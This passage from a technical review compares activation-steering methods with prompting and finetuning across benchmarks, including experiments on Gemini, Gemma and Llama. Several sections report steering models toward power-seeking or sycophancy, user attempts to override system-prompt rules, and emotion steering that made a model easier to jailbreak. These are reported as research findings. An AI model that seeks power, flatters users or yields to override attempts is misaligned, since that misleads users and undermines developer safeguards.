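Every score was higher with both vectors than with one. Subbiah and colleagues found the opposite for writing styles, where adding a second trait weakened the first. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking are closely related, so their vectors probably overlap, and adding both may steer harder in a shared direction. The second pair has less in common, but in both behaviours the model goes along with a question it would normally reject. Cao and colleagues did not report whether the text stayed coherent.

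The vectors barely affected general knowledge. Accuracy on a sample of 1,710 MMLU questions was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with the four persona vectors at strengths of 1 and −1. There are no MMLU results for a strength of 2, which produced the most striking examples. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure whether steering makes the model's writing worse.

BiPO raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 for CAA. When the model was asked whether NATO is a multinational rock band, adding the hallucination vector produced agreement and subtracting it produced a correction.

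A vector trained on Llama 2 7B Chat also steered Vicuna 7B, a chatbot finetuned from Llama 2, and a version of Llama 2 Chat that other developers had adapted to Chinese with a LoRA. The vector worked on the Chinese version even when the questions were in Chinese. This transfer is useful for developers who maintain several versions of one model, but it doesn't suggest that vectors transfer between model families, whose activations don't share coordinates.

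Cao and colleagues also compared BiPO with a LoRA trained on the same power-seeking data with DPO. Scaling the LoRA up or down changed behaviour over a much narrower range than scaling the vector. However, they trained the LoRA for 2 passes through the data and the vector for 20, and only the vector was trained to produce the opposite behaviour when subtracted.

### A retest on Gemma 2

*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry et al., 2026) compared BiPO with CAA for steering Gemma 2 2B to follow the customs of particular countries that share a language, such as Brazil and Portugal. Some prompts named the country and others left the model to infer it. The table gives results for a mixture of both. Another language model scored the written answers from 0 to 10.

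| Test | No steering | CAA | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multiple choice | 24.1% | 41.0% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Portuguese, written answers | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic, multiple choice | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Arabic, written answers | 3.00 | 2.10 | 3.10 | 3.27 |

In Portuguese, CAA did far better than BiPO on multiple-choice questions but halved the score for written answers, which BiPO slightly improved. This supports the argument that CAA vectors capture more about choosing an option than about the behaviour behind it. But part of the drop may simply come from steering too strongly. Bounhar and colleagues found that CAA often collapsed at strengths above 0.5, while BiPO tolerated higher strengths, so a weaker CAA vector might have lowered the score less.

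YaPO, their own method, uses a BiPO-style loss but trains the vector among the features of a sparse autoencoder. The software converts an activation to features, adds the vector, sets any negative values to zero and converts the result back:

$$h \leftarrow \text{Dec}\big(\text{ReLU}(\text{Enc}(h) + v)\big) + \big(h - \text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(h))\big)$$

The last term restores what the autoencoder loses in the conversion. In the reported examples, YaPO's training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. However, BiPO scored higher on the written answers in Portuguese, so faster training did not always produce a better vector.

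The comparison also covered four of BiPO's own tasks, including power-seeking and hallucination. CAA had the highest average score at 1.90, followed by YaPO at 1.76, BiPO at 1.68 and the unsteered model at 1.65. *YaPO* presents this as a check on whether its cultural vectors are too specialised, so the vectors may not have been trained for these tasks. Even so, BiPO's large advantage over CAA on Llama 2 did not appear here.

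### The Gemini experiments

In the most demanding test of BiPO, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind tested whether steering could make Gemini 1.5 more factual than prompting or finetuning could. They turned to BiPO because early results suggested that CAA, which had worked on Gemini 1.0, did not work on 1.5.

They trained each vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, raising the score of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one. With other copies of the model, they either put the same questions in the prompt as worked examples or trained a rank-1 LoRA on them. Google updated the model partway through the project, so the table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA before and after the update.

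| Method | First version of Gemini 1.5 Flash | Updated Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | about 75% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 79% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA and steering vector | 93.3% | no better than LoRA alone |

On the first version of the model, the vector added 16 percentage points and examples in the prompt added only 4. On the second, the vector added 17.6 points to reach 92.6%, but prompting did better, at 95%. The LoRA was slightly ahead on both versions. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples in its prompt. The published curve for prompting comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which started at about 83%, so the 95% may not be from the same model as the vector's 92.6%.

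Other early successes disappeared. On the first version, the steered model's written answers to TruthfulQA questions beat the unsteered model's in 56.6% of comparisons. On the second, steering made the written answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed in blind ratings. A team within Google strongly preferred steering to a system prompt for its application before the update, but strongly preferred the system prompt afterward.

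The vector appeared to raise accuracy from 25% to 56% on one part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise that a proposed answer is made up. The researchers later discovered that their copy of the dataset had the correct and incorrect labels reversed. If that was the only error, the vector had lowered accuracy from 75% to 44%.

Steering with the vector also reduced the first version's MMLU score when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers decided that a product would need conditional steering, which is not applied to unrelated questions.

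### Learning from one example, and doubts about the test

On the first version of Gemini, one training step on one TruthfulQA question raised accuracy by 10.5 points and changed scores on three other tests by a point or less. With other random seeds, the gain was 7 points. On the second version, a single example no longer produced a significant gain, while a LoRA gained 13 points from only 16 examples. If one example had still been enough, developers could have fixed a fault in a model almost as soon as they had an example of it.

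A large gain from training on one question is suspicious, because that question can't supply the answers to hundreds of unrelated ones. The vector may have brought out knowledge the model already had, or it may have given the model information about the test.

TruthfulQA makes the second explanation plausible. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. In other questions, the correct option is the one that differs most from the rest. A program that used these two rules and never saw the questions answered two-thirds of them correctly.

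*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, acknowledges that models can pick the odd one out when they see all the options together. Their original scoring method avoided this by comparing the probability of each answer separately. They have since released a version with two options per question. Turner and Kurzeja say it is hard to draw firm conclusions about BiPO because the test may not measure truthfulness. The same doubt applies to the prompting and LoRA results.

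They also found that vectors trained with the ordinary DPO loss, without BiPO's random sign, performed about as well. This similar performance would be expected if the vector's effect was close to linear over the strengths they used. They recommend the simpler loss.

Turner called the overall result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had been sceptical of steering, with predicting it better. He still expects steering to have targeted uses, and he and Kurzeja remained interested in conditional steering with vectors trained by DPO. Their experiments are the best evidence so far on whether a trained vector adds anything to the alternatives on a commercial model, but the experiments covered one model family from 2024 and one main benchmark.

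### Preference vectors without gradient descent

If a trained vector offers little advantage over finetuning, its appeal depends on being easier to produce. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) produces a steering vector without training. Its method, PaLRS, runs the preferred and rejected responses from 100 preference pairs through the model and subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. This is close to CAA, but uses whole responses from an ordinary preference dataset.

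The subtraction gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. PaLRS picks the candidate $r$ with the largest dot product $r \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average activation of the preferred responses at that layer, and rescales it to the length of $\mu$. This rule is questionable because, as Jorgensen and colleagues showed, average activations contain a large offset unrelated to the behaviour, so the rule may favour candidates that happen to point along the offset.

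The method still appeared to work. La Cava and Tagarelli tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths word problems and programming tasks. Vectors from maths preferences raised maths scores by 2 to 10 percentage points, and vectors from programming preferences raised programming scores by a similar amount. The steered models did at least as well as copies trained with DPO, even when DPO had up to 10,000 pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B, PaLRS took about 25 seconds and DPO took about 41 minutes.

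These results probably overstate the benefit. The researchers tried different subsets of the data and steering strengths and reported the best settings, using shortened benchmarks whose scores can be off by around 2 points. The steering strength also had to be chosen carefully, because Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama began to get worse at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6, and every model was over-steered at 1.0.

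It is also unclear what the vectors represent. In OLMo 2 7B, the programming vector raised the maths score from 75% to 78%, slightly more than the maths vector did. A vector that makes answers more careful in general could produce this pattern.

### Varying an AI's warmth in a study with people

Researchers can set a steering vector's strength to any number, an advantage that benchmark accuracy doesn't capture. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used BiPO for this reason in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to give different people versions of the same chatbot that differed only in how much it tried to form a relationship with them.

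Three language models wrote the training conversations, which gave nearly 16,000 training pairs, many from longer conversations. In each pair, the preferred response was warm and personal, with humour or claims of emotion, and the rejected one was cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 candidate vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and compared how strongly each changed the behaviour and how much it damaged coherence. They chose a vector at layer 31 of the 70B model.

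The researchers then compared steering with prompts that asked for different degrees of warmth. On a 10-point scale, each unit of steering strength raised the score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent change in the prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The steered model was Llama, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. In a second, more convincing test, simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner in the middle of a conversation. The prompted models and Llama without steering shifted by about 4 points, while the steered model, at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, shifted by less than 0.25.

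An experiment needs this kind of resistance because participants could otherwise change the version of the chatbot they were given. It is a drawback for personalisation, because a user who asks a steered chatbot to be less friendly may be unable to change it unless the developer also lets them control the steering strength.

The main trial assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. On average, people found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 7.4 points out of 100, but the most appealing strength was 0.5. The difference in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth.

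People who used the warmer versions grew more attached. They were sadder when the conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

These findings are also relevant to RLHF. Annotators usually judge a response after a single exchange, when warmth is most appealing, so a reward model trained on their choices may overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a steering strength of 0.28.

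At strengths between −1 and 1, the vector left most scores on 12 benchmarks within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. But sycophancy rose steadily with warmth, from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The warmer versions therefore also agreed with people more, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

### One direction for many people

Preference pairs can also come from individuals. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, tried to reproduce the styles of 21 human maths tutors. They first finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the tutors' conversations, which gave a model of the average tutor. In each pair, the preferred response was what a particular tutor had written and the rejected one was what the average model wrote in the same situation. They used a loss similar to BiPO's, without the random sign, and steered with

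$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \delta_i\, v$$

All tutors share the vector $v$. Training also gives each tutor $i$ a positive strength $\delta_i$, and these strengths average 1. The overall strength $\alpha$ is 1 during training, and developers can change it afterwards.

In the middle part of conversations, where most of the teaching happens, a language model judged the steered response closer to the real tutor's style than the unsteered one 58.7% of the time. Steering at full strength also made responses longer. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can produce larger differences in the loss, and training partly optimized the vector to keep the model writing. BiPO's loss also sums log-probabilities, so it may have the same bias when target responses are longer than their opposites.

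The results are weaker evidence of individual personas than the win rate suggests. All tutors share one vector and have only positive strengths, so the method can vary how far it moves the model for each tutor, but not in which direction. It can't capture both what distinguishes a brief tutor and what distinguishes one who uses many emojis. The learned strengths also varied by only about 10% from tutor to tutor. Most of the improvement could therefore come from a general difference between human tutors and the finetuned model.

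*Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) is also motivated by the need for more than two options. Its method, CONFST, builds a direction from a user's past text, without finetuning the model or asking the user for instructions, and can choose among several topics or styles. The paper also proves that a good direction brings the model's output close to what the user prefers. The proof assumes that, with enough history, the direction identifies the user's preference almost with certainty, which is the hardest part to achieve for a real user.

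A single vector has a more basic limit, which Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, explain with the last layer of the model. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses first differ at one token, $z_+$ in one and $z_-$ in the other. If $e_z$ is the output vector for token $z$, the gap between their log-probabilities is

$$\log \pi(z_+ \mid x) - \log \pi(z_- \mid x) = h(x) \cdot (e_{z_+} - e_{z_-})$$

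The most direct way to widen the gap is to move $h(x)$ along the difference between the two output vectors. When this difference has roughly the same direction for most pairs, DPO has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector. This is why BiPO can approximate DPO for a behaviour such as accepting or declining power. But other pairs differ in other tokens, so no single direction works for all of them.

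Jafari and colleagues therefore train small matrices that change how the model's attention works, so the effect on the activations depends on the context. They train with the DPO loss on preference pairs from many concepts at once, and give the model the desired concept along with the question. On a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, their method, MetaSteer, scored 87.2 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 84.5 for the best existing method they tried. On a test of personality traits, the two methods scored about the same.

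The added matrices have the same form as a LoRA. MetaSteer overcomes the limits of a fixed vector by finetuning with DPO, which steering vectors were meant to make unnecessary.

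## Steering compared with prompting and finetuning

Papers on steering usually use different behaviours, models and judges, which makes their results hard to compare. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, finetuning and steering on the same test. Prompting performed best, and several later steering methods are attempts to match it.

### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench has four sets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two layers in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to apple trees". The model has to answer an ordinary request and work the concept into its answer. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept. The trained methods learn from 72 responses with the concept and 72 without it.

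GPT-4o-mini also judges the answers. It gives each one 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($s_c$), for following the request ($s_i$) and for fluency ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0. Suppose a user asks how to mend a flat bicycle tyre and the concept is apple trees:

| Answer | Concept | Request | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
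|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice with a natural mention of apple trees | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good advice with a forced mention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Good advice, no apple trees | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| An essay on apple trees | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The model leaves out the concept if the vector is too weak and ignores the request if the vector is too strong. A method with half its answers like the third row and half like the fourth would average 1 for the concept, 1 for the request and 2 for fluency, but still score 0 overall. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers pick the best strength for each concept on five requests and test it on five others.

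The overall score doesn't show how a method fails. An average of 0.9 could mean that 45% of the answers were perfect and the rest worthless, or that 90% were mediocre.

### The ranking

The table gives the average over the four sets.

| Method | How it works | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Small trained matrices that edit the activations of prompt tokens | 0.741 |
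| SFT (2B model only) | Finetuning of all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A steering vector trained by gradient descent | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | The same subtraction as in CAA | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Steering with the feature that has the matching description | 0.165 |

Prompting's lead came almost entirely from its scores on the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting and LoReFT both averaged 0.71 and SFT reached 0.68. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77. The 9B model is probably much better at following instructions, which helps prompting more than it helps a method that learns from 144 examples.

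Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This matters when asking whether steering can replace RLHF, because prompting itself depends on post-training, but someone who just wants the best answer can ignore it.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor descriptions. They matched features to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as the LoRA in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful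 for research than for products.

They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly matched the concept. In a small trial, Danish students scored some answers higher than GPT-4o-mini did, but the trial showed no clear bias for or against any steering method.

### Why BiPO fails on unlikely topics

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap with a new training objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS). They started from BiPO, which had given disappointing results on Gemini 1.5 and did very badly on AxBench.

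They suspect the problem is that BiPO compares the steered model with the unsteered one, so the loss depends only on how far the log-probabilities move. In the earlier example about running a company, declining began 12 ahead, so a change of 22.5, enough to bring the loss down to 0.1, would put accepting 10.5 ahead. An answer about bicycle tyres that mentions apple trees might begin 60 behind an ordinary answer. The same change would leave it 37.5 behind, and the model would almost never write it. But the loss would be just as low as in the first case, so further training would change little.

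This would explain why BiPO can shift a model's stance on power, where both answers are fairly plausible, but can't make it bring up an irrelevant topic.

### The RePS loss

RePS trains on pairs of a response $y_T$ that includes the concept and an ordinary response $y_O$ that doesn't. It has one term for adding the vector and another for taking the concept away:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_+) + \log \sigma(\Delta_-)\big]$$

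$$\Delta_+ = \frac{\beta_+}{|y_T|} \log \pi^{+}(y_T \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_O|} \log \pi^{+}(y_O \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{\beta_-}{|y_O|} \log \pi^{-}(y_O \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_T|} \log \pi^{-}(y_T \mid x)$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the model with the vector added at a randomly chosen positive strength, $\pi^{-}$ is the model with the vector's direction removed, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response.

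The loss differs from BiPO's in three ways. The most basic difference is that it compares the steered probabilities of the two responses directly, rather than as ratios to their probabilities under the unsteered model. A large change that still leaves the target response unlikely therefore doesn't produce a low loss.

RePS also gives extra weight to target responses that the unsteered model $\pi$ finds unlikely:

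$$\beta_+ = \max\big(\log \pi(y_O \mid x) - \log \pi(y_T \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

The weight $\beta_-$ is defined the same way with the two responses swapped, and is usually 1. Suppose both responses have 40 tokens, and their log-probabilities without steering are −40 for the ordinary response and −60 for the concept response. Then $\beta_+ = 20$, and when training starts with almost no steering, $\Delta_+ = 20 \times (-1.5) + 1 = -29$. Training gives 20 times as much weight to making the concept response more likely as to making the ordinary response less likely. In this range $-\log \sigma(\Delta_+)$ nearly equals $-\Delta_+$, so this half of the loss is close to SFT on the concept response with a light penalty on the ordinary one.

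The last change concerns the negative direction. BiPO subtracts the vector, which makes sense when a behaviour has an opposite. Apple trees have none, so RePS removes whatever the activation contains along the vector:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\, h \cdot v)}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

With $v = (0, 2)$, an activation of $(1, 3)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, while $(1, -3)$ stays the same. Subtracting the vector would move the second activation further from the concept, to $(1, -5)$.

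### How close RePS comes to prompting

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested vectors trained with all three objectives on Gemma 2, and tested 100 concepts on the larger Gemma 3 models. In the table, "language modelling" means training only the vector, using the ordinary SFT loss.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
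| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | not tested | not tested |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

RePS beat prompting at layer 10 of the smallest model, and reached 83% of prompting's score on Gemma 2 9B and 82% on Gemma 3 27B. Its score depended heavily on the layer. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the RePS vector scored 0.624, compared with 1.072 for prompting. The Gemma 3 tests allowed answers six times as long as the Gemma 2 tests did, which may explain part of the rise in scores from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

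RePS's lead over language modelling was modest and shrank to 0.04 points on the 27B model. This fits the calculation above, in which the RePS loss mostly acts like SFT. RePS's lead over BiPO was much larger, but the missing reference model may not fully explain it. BiPO's training sampled steering strengths between −1 and 1, while the other two objectives sampled theirs from a preset list. The strengths used in training can greatly affect the score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two vectors trained with language modelling for Gemma 2 9B. The one trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.024, and the one trained at varying strengths scored 0.788.

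LoRA's poor results on the larger models probably don't reflect a limit of the method either. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a longer search for training settings might improve those results, and a LoRA did slightly better than a steering vector in the Gemini experiments.

### When users try to override an instruction

The same vectors can keep a concept out of the answers, but prompting again did better under normal conditions. On Gemma 3 27B, a system prompt forbidding the concept scored 1.258 for suppression, compared with 1.031 for the RePS vector and 0.940 for the vector trained with language modelling. RePS removes the direction during training, but these tests subtracted the vector.

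The ranking changed when users tried to get around the restriction. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 simple rules of the kind a developer might put in a system prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734, while the system prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. A user can't override a vector by telling the model to ignore it, as they can with a system prompt. System prompts did worse on larger models, which are better at following instructions, including a user's instruction to ignore the developer's.

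The paper's claim that vectors were more robust in every model holds only at the better layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the RePS vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, below the 0.561 for a system prompt placed first. Against a different kind of override attempt on Gemma 3 12B, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message, but a prompt in that position is prone to leaking its contents to the user.

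This robustness is the clearest advantage of a vector over a prompt. It helps developers who want to enforce a rule, but not users who want to adjust the model themselves.

### Broad traits and exact words

AxBench's concepts, such as apple trees, don't closely resemble the preferences that RLHF deals with, since few people want an unrelated topic added to an answer. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broad level might ask for enthusiasm, the middle level for enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and the exact level for the word "hooray". GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it answered the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is again the harmonic mean. The table averages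 the results for Gemma 2 9B over the three subjects.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Even the simple subtraction used in CAA matched prompting on broad traits, but it did no better than an unsteered model on exact wording, where RePS also fell far behind prompting. A fixed vector applies the same change at every token, while a required word has to appear once, in the right place. Results on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern, although adding three worked examples to the prompt put prompting ahead on broad traits too.

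Xu and colleagues suggest this partly explains why prompting does so well on AxBench, whose concepts are often very specific. It is also encouraging for the use of steering closest to RLHF, since warmth, formality and caution are broad traits. But both benchmarks tested only one concept at a time. A one-sentence prompt can ask for a short, warm and informal answer, whereas Subbiah and colleagues found that combining vectors weakened each trait or made the text incoherent.

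### Vectors that copy a prompt

If prompting works better than a vector, researchers can study what a prompt does to the activations and try to reproduce it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response through a model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, unlike a fixed vector. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each token from its activation:

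$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match those the prompt produced. It uses only responses in which the prompt worked, so steering can in principle do better than the prompt. The researchers applied the method at either one layer or all layers.

They tested it on three personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination). The table gives the average trait score out of 100, with each method's strength set so that its text was as coherent as the prompted model's.

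| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector (difference of averages) | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, fixed strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

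Both versions that steer every layer roughly matched or beat prompting. Varying the strength helped a lot when only one layer was steered, but steering every layer at a fixed strength helped more. Doing both was hardly better than that.

On AxBench, the full method scored 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting, but this gain came with a noticeable drop in how well the answers addressed the request. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce an intervention suited to each prompt and steering instruction, had already reached 1.091 on the 9B model.

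Prompting still beat steering on formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% with steering alone. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as a request for three sections, and a single vector for "several sections" cannot specify the number. When the instructions containing numbers were excluded, the version trained directly on the responses beat prompting in three of the four models tested.

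Combining a prompt with steering at one layer worked best. It raised obedience to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B, although coherence on Mistral fell from 81.5 to 75.5. The steering method needs a prompt that already works, because it learns from that prompt's effects.

### Steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues add the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt and don't intervene during generation. The change still affects later tokens through attention. Training sets the vector's strength along with its direction, so the strength doesn't have to be tuned for each concept.

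Their best version scored 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B, slightly above RePS but well below prompting. On Qwen 2.5 32B, where they tested 100 concepts, it scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting. They then measured how much accuracy the models lost on shortened maths and general knowledge tests when required to include a concept.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: maths | Gemma 2 9B: knowledge | Qwen 2.5 32B: maths | Qwen 2.5 32B: knowledge |
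|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0% | 74.0% | 97.0% | 74.0% |
| Prompting | 88.6% | 62.1% | 93.4% | 63.8% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 66.8% | 56.2% | 79.2% | 59.2% |
| Vector on every token | 4.2% | 41.3% | 6.9% | 39.2% |

Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, because the model has to fit an irrelevant concept into a maths solution. But steering every token nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve these problems. The same kind of vector scored 0.982 on AxBench with Qwen, but none of AxBench's three scores measures whether an answer is correct.

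The maths prompts were also much longer, at around 1,000 tokens. On these, prompting had a steering score of 1.47 on Qwen, compared with 1.08 for the four-token vector, which had done slightly better than prompting on short requests. But prompting was the weakest method when the request told the model to avoid the concept, which agrees with the results on overriding system prompts. Bao and colleagues found that the four-token vector balanced robustness to such requests with accuracy better than a vector applied throughout.

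### Emotion and personality

The broadest comparison of prompting, finetuning and vectors on human-like traits is *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025). It covers four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. To test emotions, the researchers asked a steered model to choose its current emotion from a list and gave it open-ended tasks, such as describing a memory or finishing an ambiguous story. GPT-4o judged which emotion the open-ended answers expressed. The table shows some of the best settings for Llama 3.1 8B.

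| Method | Intended emotion in open-ended answers | Intended emotion chosen from list | Fluency (1 to 5) | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Prompt without examples | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector at all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT with a LoRA | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
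| DPO with a LoRA | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting with examples was the best method overall. Applying a steering vector at all layers produced more emotion in open-ended answers but made them nearly unreadable. The low DPO result is weak evidence about preference training in general, because the SFT and DPO results come from different datasets and DPO training was unstable.

Vectors did control intensity better. Telling the model to be "slightly" or "intensely" angry made little difference to how much emotion it expressed, whereas increasing the steering strength raised it steadily. Varying the number of SFT training steps also gave fairly smooth control, but a developer has to save a separate version of the model for each level.

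Personality results depended on the test. SFT and DPO changed extraversion strongly on a multiple-choice questionnaire but much less in situational answers and essays. A steering vector applied at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt in both situational answers and essays. Prompting with examples produced the widest range of scores in essays, but it pushed nearly every score in situational answers to the maximum of 5. Across all five personality traits, prompting was still the strongest method.

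The researchers also checked how steering affected safety, truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Making Llama 3.1 8B joyful led it to refuse fewer harmful requests and made it easier to jailbreak. Prompts and vectors both had this effect, so the emotion itself seems responsible. Anger made the model more toxic but also slightly less likely to leak private information, perhaps because its answers were shorter and it refused more often. Both emotions made the model less likely to correct a false statement in a question.

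Other side effects appeared with particular combinations of trait and method. A vector for agreeableness increased agreement with stereotypes, and SFT for neuroticism weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore recommend testing safety again after any change in steering. Their results suggest doing the same after adding a personality to a system prompt.

### The missing comparison with RLHF

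No published test appears to compare a steering vector with full RLHF, or with attribute-conditioned SFT, on the same model and data. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and rarely with finetuning.

The closest evidence on how steering compares with RLHF comes from comparisons with DPO. The earlier comparisons gave mixed results, and those that favoured steering did not test the methods on equal terms. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) compares SFT, DPO and CAA more evenly, using examples derived from the same survey statements about values for all three. However, it uses DPO to lower a model's endorsement of one chosen value, which is a much narrower task than making a model generally helpful.

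The 2026 benchmarks by Heyman and Vandeputte, Bao and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues also used only models released in 2024 or earlier, with at most 32 billion parameters. These models had been through post-training before they were steered. A direct test of steering as a replacement for RLHF would have to start from a model whose only post-training was SFT, then use the same preference data to train one copy with RLHF and a steering vector for another.

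Testing steering against attribute-conditioned SFT would be easier. Researchers could start with length, which the HelpSteer model's verbosity setting already controls over a wide range. They could train a length vector on the same responses and check which method comes closer to a requested length, how much each lowers answer quality, and whether either still works when the user also asks for simpler language.

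## What each method costs

A steering vector that works less well than a prompt could still be worth using if it required far fewer resources. Papers often call steering lightweight, but the term can refer to several kinds of work. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) separates one-time training, the setup for each new concept, and the extra work for each generated token. Developers also need data and the right kind of access to the model, and must repeat some of the work when the model changes.

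| Method | Data | Training | Extra work per request | Access | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Thousands to millions of comparisons | Up to four large models with PPO, two with DPO | None | Weights | Train again |
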